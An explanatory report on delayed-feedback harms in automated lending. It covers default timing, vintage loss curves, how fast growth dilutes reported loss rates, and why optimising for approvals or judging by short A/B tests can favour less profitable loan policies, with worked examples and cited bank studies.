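# Delayed-feedback harms in automated lending: how optimising for approvals can hide later losses

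## How an automated loan decision is made and when its outcome is known

In automated lending, software replaces the loan officer in deciding whether to lend to an applicant and at what price. An unsecured personal loan, which is not backed by property such as a house or car, can go from application to payout without anyone looking at the file. Upstart is an American company whose platform arranges loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), 91% of the loans it arranged in 2025 needed no human involvement on Upstart's side.

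A lender knows within seconds whether its software approved an application and within days whether the applicant took the loan, but it takes months or years to learn whether the borrower repaid it. A delayed-feedback harm is damage to the lender, the borrower or whoever has bought the loan that builds up during those months or years, while the early figures on approvals and loans taken up look good.

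A hypothetical loan shows where the gap between a lending decision and its known outcome comes from. A borrower applies on 13 January 2025 for an unsecured loan of $10,000, to be repaid in 36 equal monthly instalments, and stops paying in the autumn. The intervals between these events are realistic.

| Step | Typical time | Example loan |
|---|---|---|
| Application and data collection | Minutes | 13 January 2025 |
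| Predicted risk, cut-off, price and offer | Under a minute to the same day; up to seven business days at some lenders | 13 January 2025 |
| Identity and income checks, acceptance | Same day to several days | 14 January 2025 |
| Funding | Same day to four business days | 15 January 2025 |
| First instalment due | One month after funding | 15 February 2025 |
| First missed payment | Any month of the term | 15 October 2025 |
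| Default, at 90 days past due | Three months after the missed payment | 13 January 2026 |
| Charge-off, when the lender writes the loan down as a loss | 120 days past due, by the end of that month | 28 February 2026 |
| Recovery of part of the debt | Months or years later, if at all | After February 2026 |
| Last scheduled instalment | 36 months after funding | 15 January 2028 |

### From application to funding

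The system first collects data from the application form and from a credit bureau, which usually supplies a credit score. The best-known American score is FICO. *Fintech Innovations in Banking* (Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, 2025) lists its components: payment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each. FICO does not use salary, education or employment history, but many online lenders add such "alternative" data themselves. Upstart says its personal loan model uses over 2,500 variables, including employment, bank transactions and how the applicant interacts with the application.

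Next, the software applies fixed rules set by each bank on Upstart's platform, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum debt-to-income ratio. This happens before any model runs, so most refusals on the platform are made by these rules rather than by a model.

If the application passes, a model estimates its probability of default. Older scorecards produce one number for the whole loan. Newer models often produce one for each month, the hazard rate: the chance that a loan which has survived so far defaults in this month. Lee and Lee (2025), in *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis*, build a model of this kind on US mortgage data and convert the monthly rates into a cumulative probability. With hazard rates h₁ to h₃₆, and leaving aside borrowers who repay early, the probability of default at some point in the term is

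1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₃₆).

A steady hazard of 0.5% a month, which looks tiny, comes to about 16.5% over three years.

The lender then compares the predicted risk with its cut-off, the level above which it declines an application. On a platform that prices each loan individually, the cut-off depends partly on price. Upstart feeds the predicted chances of default and of early repayment into a pricing engine, together with the return the lender wants and the highest annual rate it allows. An applicant whose risk would require a rate above that maximum in effect gets no offer. The system offers the example borrower $10,000 at 20% a year, with payments of $371.64 a month.

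This process can be very quick. Citi, a large US bank, promises some applicants a response in under 60 seconds in its customer guide *How long does it take to get a personal loan?*, but says other lenders may need up to seven business days. The borrower must still accept the offer, pass the identity and income checks and sign. After that, the bank usually starts the transfer on the same or the next business day, according to the online lender Upstart's *Loan disbursement timeline*. Upgrade, another online lender, says in *How long does it take to receive the funds* that the money takes one to four business days to become available.

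So by the end of the week the lender has its approval, its acceptance and its new loan. It knows nothing yet about repayment.

### Missed payments, default and charge-off

Default means failure to repay as agreed, but a borrower who pays eight instalments and misses the ninth rarely counts as having defaulted, since many people who miss one payment catch up. Lenders usually record a default once payments are a set number of days late. Ninety days is a common choice, but Lee and Lee use 60.

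American banks have less freedom over when to charge off a loan, which means writing it down as a loss in their accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Uniform Retail-Credit Classification and Account-Management Policy*, which the US banking agencies issued jointly in 2000, sets outer limits. A bank should generally class a consumer loan as "substandard", meaning it has a well-defined weakness, at 90 days past due. It should charge off an instalment loan ("closed-end" credit) at 120 days and revolving credit such as a credit card ("open-end" credit) at 180 days. In both cases it has until the end of the month in which the limit falls. If the borrower had missed the same October payment on a credit card, the bank could have waited until 30 April 2026, two months longer than on her loan.

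Banks must record some losses sooner. Under the policy, a bank has 60 days to do so after notice of a borrower's bankruptcy, unless it can show that repayment is likely, and 90 days after it discovers fraud. The ordinary limits apply if they fall earlier. Banks may also adopt stricter rules.

Banks have some discretion in how they count the days a loan is past due. A bank may treat a payment of 90% or more of the instalment as a full one, or it may add up the shortfalls. The Federal Reserve policy illustrates the second method with a borrower who owes $300 a month and pays $150 for six months, which leaves her $900 short and therefore three full months past due. A bank can also grant an extension, which moves the missed payments to the end of the loan and shows the account as current from that day. If this report's example borrower had received one in early December, she would have defaulted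 months later or not at all. The policy accepts extensions for borrowers who show a renewed willingness and ability to pay, but warns that a permissive approach can "cloud the true performance" of a portfolio.

At charge-off the borrower still owes about $8,260 of the original $10,000, not counting unpaid interest, and she continues to owe it afterwards. The lender or a collection agency may recover some of it, which reduces the final loss. In 2025 Upstart received $17.6 million from borrowers on loans it held itself and had already charged off.

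### Vintages, labels and the wait for a result

Lenders judge loans in groups called vintages, each made up of the loans a lender makes in the same month or quarter. A loan's age is measured in months on book, counted from the month of origination. The example loan, from the January 2025 vintage, defaults at about 12 months on book and reaches charge-off at 13. As a vintage ages, or seasons, its defaults become visible. A loss curve plots a vintage's accumulated losses against months on book. Analysts are wary of loans with little seasoning. For example, KBRA, a credit rating agency, left two pools of Upstart loans out of a recent rating review because they were less than six months seasoned.

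The model learns from each old loan's label, which records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Label delay is the time between the lending decision and the arrival of that label, which is exactly a year for the example loan. Bankruptcy and fraud aside, the delay can hardly be shorter than four months. A borrower who took the same loan and never paid would miss her first instalment on 15 February and reach 90 days past due on 16 May, four months after funding. No choice of model can bring that date forward. A lender can shorten the wait by a month if it counts defaults from 60 days, but it will then label as bad some borrowers who would have caught up.

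A lender can label a loan bad as soon as it defaults, but a 36-month loan in good standing at month 12 could still default later. Its good label becomes certain only at month 36, unless the borrower pays it off early. Lee and Lee describe how lenders using conventional scorecards wait for a performance window of two or three years to end before marking each loan good or bad. Declined applicants never receive a label, a problem known as selective labels.

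Until a loan's outcome is known, lenders rely on forecasts, which can change. At the end of 2025, Upstart expected its core personal loans from the second quarter of 2024 onwards to earn the returns it had targeted when it priced them. By 30 June 2026, it had added the vintage from the fourth quarter of 2024, then 18 to 21 months old, to those it expected to fall short (*Form 10-Q/A*, 2026). The two forecasts are not exactly comparable, because the later one covers all personal loans except small-dollar ones, a broader group than the "core" loans. Still, the vintage's expected returns were apparently not settled a year and a half after origination.

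Matured outcomes are the repayment results of loans old enough that most of the defaults among them have already occurred. Fast metrics are the measures a lender has within hours or days of a decision.

| Measure | Kind | When the lender knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate: share of applications the lender offers to fund | Fast metric | Seconds to days |
| Conversion rate: share of applications or rate enquiries that become funded loans | Fast metric | Days |
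| Loan volume and origination fees | Fast metric | Days |
| Default rate of a vintage | Matured outcome | Often two to three years |
| Loss after recoveries, and return against target | Matured outcome | Around the end of the term, sometimes later |

A missed first payment falls between the two groups. It is an early indicator, a sign that arrives within weeks and may help predict the matured outcome.

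Fast metrics have their own ambiguities. Upstart defines its conversion rate as the number of loans divided by the number of rate enquiries it believes to be legitimate, and reports a rise from 9.8% in 2023 to 15.1% in 2024 and 19.4% in 2025. In late 2025 it changed how it counts enquiries and restated the earlier figures to keep the years comparable, which lowered them by up to three percentage points. Other lenders may use a different denominator. A higher rate means that a larger share of enquiries end in a loan, but the rate alone doesn't show whether this is because the model has found good borrowers it used to miss, the price has fallen or the lender has relaxed its standards.

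### Who earns at origination and who bears the loss

When a loan is made through a platform, the early income and the later loss often end up in different accounts. They would end up in the same accounts if one bank made the loan, kept it and collected the payments. Suppose instead that Upstart arranges the example loan, a partner bank makes it and an investment fund buys it.

Upstart earns most of its fee revenue when a loan is made. It charges the bank platform and referral fees, which it determines each time a loan originates, generally as a percentage of the amount lent. These fees, together with some smaller ones from car dealers and home-equity borrowers, came to $793.0 million in 2025, or 83% of its fee revenue of $950.0 million. Most of the rest comes in over the life of the loans. Upstart collects payments for whoever holds the loan, in return for a monthly percentage of the outstanding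 balance. It also receives late-payment fees from borrowers and charges the holders for collections.

The bank that sells the loan receives a one-time premium after holding the loan for a minimum period, and then a monthly trailing fee that depends on the borrower's payments. The trailing fee gives the bank only a small stake in repayment, since premiums and trailing fees together came to $18.2 million in 2025, when the platform arranged $11.0 billion of lending.

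The fund receives the borrower's principal and interest, minus the servicing fee. When she defaults, the fund loses the unpaid $8,260, minus any recovery. If the bank had kept the loan, it would bear the loss. Upstart reports that, of the amount lent through its platform in 2025, institutional investors bought 64%, partner banks and credit unions kept or bought 26%, and Upstart held the remaining 10%.

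The platform also has money at risk. At the end of June 2026 Upstart held $1.06 billion of loans on its own balance sheet, and its markdowns and similar adjustments for the quarter came to $27.8 million. More than half of its funding comes through longer-term commitments and co-investment deals, in which it shares some of the gain or loss when loans perform differently from its expectations. It also needs investors to keep buying loans. When they pulled back in 2022, largely out of worry about the economy, funding for new loans became scarce. These risks give the company reasons to care about repayment, but they take effect slowly, and by then the company has already recorded the origination fee. In the second quarter of 2026, fees of all kinds made up $348.0 million of Upstart's $364.7 million in revenue, a total that is net of interest costs and those markdowns.

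### Daily decisions, late results

The central problem is that a lender can change its model, cut-off or prices every day, but the results of each change take months to arrive. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* (2026) describes updating the company's model throughout the year, with a major new version, Model 25, at the end of 2025. By early October 2026, the oldest loans made since that release were about nine months old and most of their instalments were still to come, although their approval and conversion rates had been complete since the week of the decision. A lender that adjusts its cut-off daily would do so roughly 120 more times before the first loan made under today's setting could reach 90 days past due.

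## How losses build up in a loan vintage and how growth hides them

Defaults in a loan vintage arrive unevenly, with almost none in the first few months, then many, then fewer again. A lender that knows this pattern can compare a nine-month-old vintage with earlier ones at the same age, and may notice trouble long before its final outcomes are known. The loss rate on the whole portfolio is a much poorer guide. New loans add to the portfolio's balance immediately but produce losses only months later, so the rate can fall while the lending gets worse.

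### From a monthly hazard to a default curve

For a whole vintage, the hazard in month t, written hₜ, is the number of loans that default during that month divided by the number that had been neither repaid nor defaulted on when the month began. If 1,000 such loans remain at the start of month 8 and six of them default during the month, h₈ is 0.6%.

To turn hazards into a curve, let Sₜ be the share of the original vintage still open after t months, starting from S₀ = 1. Leaving early repayment aside, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ × (1 − hₜ). The share of the original vintage that defaults in month t is hₜ × Sₜ₋₁, and the cumulative default curve is the running total:

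Fₜ = h₁S₀ + h₂S₁ + … + hₜSₜ₋₁ = 1 − Sₜ

This is the formula for a single loan's probability of default, now applied to a group and followed month by month.

Early repayment reduces the share of a vintage that defaults. Lautier, Pozdnyakov and Yan (2022), in *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans*, treat default and prepayment as "competing risks", meaning that a loan that ends one way can't end the other. If pₜ is the share of open loans that borrowers pay off early in month t, then Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ × (1 − hₜ − pₜ). The formula for Fₜ stays the same, but Fₜ no longer equals 1 − Sₜ. If 2% of open loans prepay each month, the steady 0.5% hazard from the previous section produces 12.0% defaults over three years instead of 16.5%. A vintage can therefore have a lower default curve only because more of its borrowers refinanced elsewhere.

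In *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9*, a tutorial built on 90,000 South African mortgages, Botha and Verster (2025) warn that dropping open loans, whose outcome is still unknown, can badly bias default estimates. A hazard model avoids this by counting each loan only for the months in which the lender observed it. They also point out that default is not always final, because a borrower can catch up and default again later. Whoever draws a vintage's default curve therefore has to decide whether to count only first defaults.

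The slope of the curve in any month is hₜ × Sₜ₋₁. The curve stays flat for about the first four months because a loan can't default sooner. Suppose the hazard is then 1% a month up to month 12, 0.5% a month in the second year and 0.2% a month in the third, with no prepayment. Cumulative default reaches 7.7% at month 12, 13.1% at month 24 and 15.2% at month 36. The curve flattens mostly because the hazard has dropped, and partly because fewer loans are left to default.

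A vintage's average hazard can fall even if no borrower becomes safer. Suppose half the borrowers have a constant hazard of 2% a month and the other half 0.2%. The average starts at 1.1% and falls to about 0.8% after three years, because the riskier borrowers default faster and so make up a shrinking share of those who remain.

An early default costs the lender more than a late one because the borrower has repaid less, though later recoveries reduce the loss. Losses appear some time after default, and the delay depends on the product. For the unsecured loan in the previous section, charge-off came within seven weeks of default. Mortgages take longer. In the residential mortgage data behind *Deriving the term-structure of loan write-off risk under IFRS 9* (2026), the monthly chance of a write-off is low just after default, probably because the bank is still trying to collect, then peaks and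 declines.

### Published curves for car loans and mortgages

Lautier and colleagues plot cumulative defaults for three pools of American car loans that lenders had bundled and sold to investors. All three curves climb steeply at first and then flatten, and the two pools of riskier borrowers end far above the third. They then study 58,118 used-car loans with terms of 72 or 73 months, drawn from four such pools that began paying investors in spring 2017. They count three consecutive missed payments as default, sort the loans into risk bands by interest rate, and follow them for 44 to 52 months.

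| Risk band | Interest rate | Loans | Defaulted | Still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime | 20% and over | 21,630 | 52% | 16% |
| Subprime | 15–20% | 21,332 | 37% | 22% |
| Near-prime | 10–15% | 6,677 | 21% | 30% |
| Prime | 5–10% | 6,300 | 10% | 41% |
| Super-prime | 0–5% | 2,179 | 4% | 44% |

These are not quite lifetime default rates, because some of the open loans will still default and the data exclude loans that failed before the lender assembled the pool.

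The bands differ most early on. In conference slides, Lautier, Pozdnyakov and Yan (2023) compared hazards at each loan age and estimated that near-prime loans become about as safe as prime ones after 13 months, subprime loans after 42 and deep subprime loans after 50. The later figures deserve some caution because the test treats two bands as equal once their confidence intervals overlap for three months running, and the intervals widen as fewer loans remain. The observation period also includes the pandemic, which the researchers accept played some role. Still, the broad pattern matches the flattening curves. The cumulative gap between the bands remains because a cumulative curve can't come back down.

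Prime mortgages produce a much lower and slower curve. For American mortgages made in July 2021, Lee and Lee's model predicts a hazard of about 0.07% a month within the first three months and a peak of only about 0.08%, at month 27. Even if the hazard stayed at that peak for three years, fewer than 3% of the loans would default. The comparison is rough, because Lee and Lee count default from 60 days past due and their model underpredicted defaults in 2022 and 2023. But it shows why a lender can't use the curve for one product to judge another.

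### Reading a vintage chart at equal months on book

A vintage chart puts the cumulative curves of several vintages on the same axes. Each curve's denominator is the number of loans (or the amount) originally made in that vintage, so later lending cannot change it. The same information fits in a table. Here is what a hypothetical lender might see in January 2026:

| Vintage | 6 months on book | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
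|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| July 2024 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 4.9% | |
| January 2025 | 1.5% | 4.2% | | |
| July 2025 | 2.0% | | | |

At six months on book, the only age all four vintages have reached, cumulative default has doubled from 1.0% in the oldest vintage to 2.0% in the newest. The latest figures for each vintage, from oldest to newest, are 5.6%, 4.9%, 4.2% and 2.0%. These can look like an improvement in lending, but they fall only because the newer vintages have had less time to default.

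People who analyse pools of loans look for what Lautier and colleagues call "peel back", a sudden upward departure from the usual curve. One way to tell whether weak lending standards or a weak economy caused it is to use the models Botha and Verster describe, which split a default rate into the effects of loan age, origination date and calendar time.

The effects of a loan's vintage and its age are easy to confuse. Tan and Soo (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Vintage-Based Credit Scoring*, plot credit card payment status by month and find that slightly late payments become less common over time. From this one chart they conclude both that newer vintages are safer and that risk falls as loans mature, but a chart with a single time axis can't separate the two effects.

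Comparing vintages at the same age can also mislead. If a lender moves from 36-month to 60-month loans, or starts granting more extensions, its loss curves will change shape. A vintage may have more defaults than earlier ones had at the same age simply because its defaults happen sooner, even if the final total is no higher. A lender has to test how well early indicators predict the final result.

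### How growth dilutes the loss rate

Many lenders also report a single loss rate for the whole portfolio, calculated as this month's losses divided by the outstanding balance. The losses come from loans made many months ago, but the balance includes loans made last week. This mismatch distorts the rate little when lending volume is steady, but when volume is growing, the rate drops for reasons unrelated to loan quality.

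A hypothetical lender makes $100m of loans a month. Each loan stays outstanding for 24 months, and no principal is repaid until the end. Each vintage loses 5% of its principal exactly 12 months after origination. The balance is 24 × $100m = $2,400m and monthly losses are $5m, so the loss rate is 0.208% a month.

From month 1 the lender loosens its cut-off. Volume grows by 10% a month, to $110m, $121m and so on, and lifetime losses on the new loans double to 10%. At month 12 the losses still come from the last old vintage, month 0, so they are still $5m. The balance now holds twelve old vintages worth $1,200m and twelve new ones worth $2,352m. The reported rate is $5m ÷ $3,552m, or 0.141%, almost a third lower than before the change.

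| Month | Losses that month | Balance if growth stops after month 12 | Loss rate | Balance if growth continues | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0m | $2,400m | 0.208% | $2,400m | 0.208% |
| 6 | $5.0m | $2,649m | 0.189% | $2,649m | 0.189% |
| 12 | $5.0m | $3,552m | 0.141% | $3,552m | 0.141% |
| 13 | $11.0m | $3,766m | 0.292% | $3,797m | 0.290% |
| 18 | $17.7m | $4,835m | 0.366% | $5,616m | 0.315% |
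| 24 | $31.4m | $6,118m | 0.513% | $9,735m | 0.322% |

If volume levels off after month 12 at $313.8m a month, the rate peaks at 0.513% in month 24. It rises above its eventual level because losses from the big month-12 vintage arrive while the balance still contains smaller vintages from earlier months. By month 35 every vintage in the balance is the same size and the rate settles at 0.417%, exactly twice the original.

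If growth continues at 10% a month, the rate is 0.322% at month 24 and stays there while that growth lasts, so the lender never reports the 0.417% that its loans would show at constant volume. But by month 24 it has to find borrowers and funding for $985m of loans a month, nearly ten times the original volume. A platform that relies on outside investors to buy its loans may not be able to control when growth stops.

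The 0.141% at month 12 would be the same whether the new loans' lifetime losses were 5%, 10% or 30%. By then the lender has made $2,352m of loans that will lose about $235m, but none of that loss has appeared yet.

A vintage chart shows a loss rate that later lending doesn't dilute. In month 13 of this example, the lender can divide the $11m of losses by the $110m vintage that produced them and get 10%. The chart wouldn't have given an earlier warning, because no new loan reaches the age at which losses occur before month 13.

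The example simplifies real loans in ways that understate some effects and overstate others. Most personal loans amortise, meaning that the borrower repays principal every month. This shrinks the balance of the old loans, so new loans dilute the loss rate more. If the example loans repaid principal in equal steps over 24 months, the reported rate would fall by 44% by month 12 instead of 32%. But real losses are spread over many months, so some would appear before month 13 and the jump would be more gradual. The example also leaves out early repayment, recoveries and interest, and keeps lost loans in the balance. A lender that charged the new borrowers enough interest could in principle earn more despite the higher losses.

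It also leaves out provisions, the sums a lender sets aside for losses it expects. Under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard that Botha and Verster discuss, a lender books the losses it expects over the next 12 months even on a healthy loan. Once the loan's credit risk has risen significantly, the lender books the losses it expects over the loan's remaining life. Expected losses therefore appear in the accounts before borrowers default, but their size depends on the lender's own forecast. If the lender in the example still expected lifetime losses of 5%, it would set aside $15.7m against the loans made in month 12, which will lose $31.4m.

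### What happened to banks that grew quickly

Bank data show a similar fall and rise. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, used data from 1972 onwards to sort 664 listed US banks each year into four equal groups by loan growth over the previous three years. They compared the fastest-growing group with the slowest, controlling for conditions common to all banks in a given year.

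| Fastest-growing banks minus slowest | End of the growth period | Three years later | Average for all banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan loss provisions, as a share of loans | −0.381 points | +0.174 points | 0.68% |
| Return on assets | +0.21 points | −0.16 points | 0.77% |

Investors didn't expect the reversal. Over the next three years, the fastest growers' shares underperformed the slowest growers' by more than 12 percentage points, after adjusting for a benchmark. Stock analysts expected the fast growers' long-run earnings growth to be 1.9 percentage points higher than the slow growers'. Fahlenbrach and colleagues conclude that these banks made riskier loans without fully realising it. The journal version, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018), has the same main findings.

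The share prices are good evidence that the losses were a surprise. The provisions are weaker evidence that the loans were worse, because growth alone can produce some of the same reversal. In the worked example, if lifetime losses had stayed at 5% and growth had stopped after month 12, the rate would still have fallen from 0.208% to 0.141% and then risen to 0.256%. Banks grow far more slowly than that lender, whose volume more than triples in a year, so the effect on them should be smaller. American accounting rules in that period also required banks to provide for losses that had probably already occurred, not for all the losses they expected, so low provisions in a boom don't prove that a bank was unaware of the risk.

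The signs of riskier lending come mainly from banks that grew by making loans themselves, not from those that bought other banks. This result fits both explanations. Fahlenbrach and colleagues take it to mean that the banks' own new loans were poor. But loans acquired in a merger are already partly seasoned, so they also dilute a bank's loss rate less.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. Foos, Norden and Weber (2010), in *Loan growth and riskiness of banks*, used data on more than 16,000 banks in 16 countries between 1997 and 2007. They found that unusually fast loan growth was followed by higher provisions over the next three years and by lower capital ratios. Relative interest income also fell, which suggests that the banks were not charging enough to cover the extra risk. In Spain, researchers found higher shares of problem loans at savings banks, but not at commercial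 banks, three years after fast growth. A later study of Spanish banks found the effect after four years.

The main exception comes from Norway. Kvisgaard and Vale (2018), in *Lending growth, non-performing loans and loan losses*, a memo from Norway's central bank, followed Norwegian banks from 1996 to 2016 and measured how far each bank's lending growth, excluding mortgages, departed from that year's median. They looked only at growth two to four years earlier, in part because more recent growth directly affects the denominator of the loss ratio. Faster growth predicted more problem loans two to three years later, but the effect was too small to matter much in practice, which may be partly because the period was calm for Norwegian banks. When Kvisgaard and Vale allowed the effect to vary with the speed of growth, they found a much stronger link to loan losses in the second-fastest-growing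 group of banks, but not to their other two measures of problem loans.

The sample also contains very little of the lending that most resembles an online personal-loan business. A few new Norwegian banks specialising in credit cards and other unsecured household loans had been growing by more than 40% a year since 2011, while other banks mostly grew by less than 10%. Because the method needs several years of past growth data for each bank, the study includes only two of these new lenders, one with four years of data and the other with six.

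## What happens when a system is optimised for approvals

The growing lender in the previous section chose to loosen its cut-off. An automated system can make the same change without anyone deciding to take more risk, because its developers set it to maximise approvals. Extra approvals add to profit as long as the extra loans are good. After that, each further approval improves the lender's fast metrics but reduces its profit, and the lender finds out about the lower profit months later.

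### Two objectives and a break-even point

Suppose a lender has n applicants. Let aᵢ be 1 if the system approves applicant i and 0 if it declines, and let pᵢ be the probability that this applicant would default. A repaid loan earns the lender g over its lifetime, and a default costs it l. Both are net amounts that include interest, fees, funding costs and recoveries. For simplicity, we assume everyone who gets an offer accepts it.

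| Objective | Formula | Policy that maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans approved | a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ | Approve everyone |
| Expected lifetime profit | Sum over all applicants of aᵢ × [g(1 − pᵢ) − l pᵢ] | Approve only applicants whose bracket is positive |

The formula for approvals doesn't contain the default probability, so a system that maximises it has no reason to decline anyone. In the profit formula, approving an applicant adds g(1 − p) − lp, which is the gain times the chance of repayment minus the loss times the chance of default. The lender breaks even when this equals zero:

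g(1 − p) = lp, so g = p(g + l), so p = g/(g + l)

A loan is worth making on average if its probability of default is below the break-even probability, and the lender should decline it if the probability is higher. The break-even probability tends to be low because a default usually costs much more than a repaid loan earns. If a default costs six times the gain on a good loan, the break-even probability is 1/7, or 14.3%. If a default costs ten times the gain, it falls to 1/11, or 9.1%.

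### Five groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants in five groups of 2,000, with default probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 18% and 30%. The lender earns $100 on a repaid loan, including a $50 fee that it books on the first day. It loses $600 on a default, after counting the fee. The break-even default probability is therefore 100/700, or 14.3%, so the lender should approve only the three safest groups.

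| Riskiest group approved | Expected profit per loan in that group | Profit from that group | Total fees | Total lifetime profit | Average default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $86 | $172,000 | $100,000 | $172,000 | 2.0% |
| 5% | $65 | $130,000 | $200,000 | $302,000 | 3.5% |
| 10% | $30 | $60,000 | $300,000 | $362,000 | 5.7% |
| 18% | −$26 | −$52,000 | $400,000 | $310,000 | 8.8% |
| 30% | −$110 | −$220,000 | $500,000 | $90,000 | 13.0% |

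Fees rise by $100,000 with every group the lender adds, but lifetime profit peaks at $362,000 with three groups, then falls to $310,000 with four and $90,000 with five.

A lender that looks only at averages could miss this. With all five groups approved, the average default rate is 13.0%, which is below break-even, so the portfolio still makes money. But it makes $272,000 less than it could have, because losses on bad loans offset some of the profit from good ones. The right cut-off depends on the marginal loan, the riskiest one the lender is still willing to make.

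The break-even point also depends on numbers the lender can only estimate when it makes the loan. If better debt collection reduced the loss on a default from $600 to $450, the break-even point would rise to 18.2% and the lender would earn about $1 a loan on the 18% group. If a recession instead raised every group's default probability by half, the 10% group would default at 15%, the lender would lose $5 a loan on it, and the best policy would have been to approve only two groups.

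The calculation also assumes that one company receives both the fee and the loan's later profit or loss. A platform that kept the $50 fee and passed all losses to the loans' buyers would profit most by approving all five groups, at least until the buyers noticed the losses.

### Why approvals stop tracking profit

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s, when writing about monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

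In the example, approvals are a good guide to profit as long as the marginal loan is profitable. Suppose the lender has only used cut-offs that admitted one, two or three groups. In its records, profit rose every time it approved more people. Going from one group to three added 4,000 loans and $190,000. A manager who expected the next 4,000 loans to do the same would forecast a profit of $552,000 with all five groups, but would get $90,000. The records are accurate, but they come from a period when the lender declined everyone whose risk was above the break-even level. A system that maximises approvals will approve those applicants too.

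A lender can also approve more applicants without lowering its standards if it finds a better way to tell safer applicants from riskier ones. Suppose new data showed that half the applicants in the 18% group have a default probability of 6% and the other half 30%. The lender could approve the safer 1,000, who would earn it $58 each, and lifetime profit would rise from $362,000 to $420,000.

Something like this seems to have happened at some large American banks. Jagtiani and colleagues studied banks that gained access to alternative data and newer credit models by partnering with financial technology companies. These banks offered larger credit card limits to people with low or missing credit scores, and card default rates fell among nonprime borrowers with missing scores. Default rates on mortgages to nonprime borrowers fell too, although the banks didn't make those loans any larger. The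 banks chose to enter these partnerships, so other changes they made at the time may explain part of the improvement.

An approvals target rewards both ways of growing, but it rewards lowering standards more. In the example, approving only the safer half of the 18% group brings total fees to $350,000, while approving the whole group brings them to $400,000.

### How a two-week test picks the worse policy

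Online companies often choose between two versions of a product with an A/B test, which assigns people to the versions at random and compares the results. Suppose the lender tests two cut-offs on 20,000 applicants over two weeks. Policy A approves the three safest groups, and policy B approves the four safest. Each policy gets 10,000 applicants with the same mix of risk.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
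|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 80% |
| Fees after two weeks | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Loans 90 days past due after two weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Expected lifetime profit | $362,000 | $310,000 |

On day 14, policy B is ahead by $100,000 in fees. No instalment is due yet, so no borrower under either policy has missed a payment. If the lender chooses a policy then, it will adopt B and give up an expected $52,000 for every 10,000 applicants.

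The randomisation works here, and the sample is more than large enough to compare fees. The difference in fees is about 30 times its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance. A bigger sample would only make the lender more certain that B earns more fees.

The lender could stop assigning applicants after two weeks, as planned, but it would have to follow the loans for much longer before choosing a winner. As the first section showed, even a borrower who never pays anything takes four months to reach 90 days past due. Even after a longer follow-up, the lifetime profit result would be much less convincing statistically than the fee result, though more useful. Assuming that borrowers default independently of each other, the $52,000 difference in lifetime profit is only about 2.4 times its standard error.

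### When approvals are a sound target

A fast metric can be a reasonable target when the change under test has little effect on who borrows or on what terms. If a lender fixes a confusing page in its application form without changing its cut-off or prices, a higher conversion rate is probably good news. It would still be worth checking that the borrowers who used to give up on the form aren't riskier than predicted.

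Approvals can also be a sound target if a reliable risk limit accounts for the losses that the target ignores. If the system in the five-group example has to maximise approvals without approving anyone whose risk is above 14.3%, it will approve exactly three groups and earn $362,000.

This only works if the limit applies to each loan. A lender that capped the average default rate at 10% would approve four of the five groups, since those four average 8.8%. If it capped the average at the break-even rate of 14.3%, it would approve all five.

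The predictions also have to be accurate for the loans that the system approves. Suppose everyone in the 18% group really has an 18% risk, but the model rates half of them at 14% and half at 22%. The 1,000 applicants rated at 14% fall within the limit and lose the lender $26,000, while the lender declines the 1,000 rated at 22%. The errors cancel out across the applicants but not across the loans, because the lender funds only the people whose risk the model has underestimated. An approvals target makes this worse because it pushes the system to find as many applicants as possible who look just safe enough.

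### When an American bank paid its loan officers for volume

Banks faced a version of this problem long before they automated lending, because they have often paid loan officers according to how much they lend. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, studied a large US commercial bank that tried this in 2005. To encourage its small-business loan officers in New England to find new customers, the bank moved about half of them from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a monthly bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how fast the officer reached decisions.

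As a safeguard, the bank made officers ineligible for the bonus if reviewers judged the underwriting unsatisfactory on more than 5% of their approvals.

An earlier merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and it introduced the bonus for everyone on one of them. The choice of officers therefore wasn't random, but Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the two groups' applications or loans in 2004, the year before the pilot. They then compared how each group's results changed in 2005, using more than 30,000 applications handled by more than 130 officers.

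Most of the early results looked good. Officers on the bonus approved 59% of applications, compared with 51% for colleagues on a salary. They made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. They also reached decisions about three days faster, and fewer of the applicants they approved later withdrew.

However, the growth came from approving more of the existing applicants and lending them more, not from finding new customers. About 17% of the bonus group's loans were larger than the borrower had asked for, compared with about 3% in the other group. According to the article's abstract, the officers attracted new applications, but the analysis in the 2017 working-paper version by Agarwal and Ben-David finds no increase in their number.

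A loan counted as a default if it was at least 90 days past due within a year. The default rate was 5.2% for the bonus group, about 24% higher than the comparison group's 4.2%. As a rough estimate, if the usual 100 loans still produced 4.2 defaults and 131 loans produced 6.8, the 31 extra loans accounted for 2.6 defaults, a rate of about 8.4%. This overstates the risk of the extra loans, because Agarwal and Ben-David trace about half of the rise in defaults to loans larger than the borrower had requested, and some of those borrowers would have got a smaller loan anyway. Whether the new lending lost money depends on the bank's gains and losses per loan, and the study measures defaults rather than profit.

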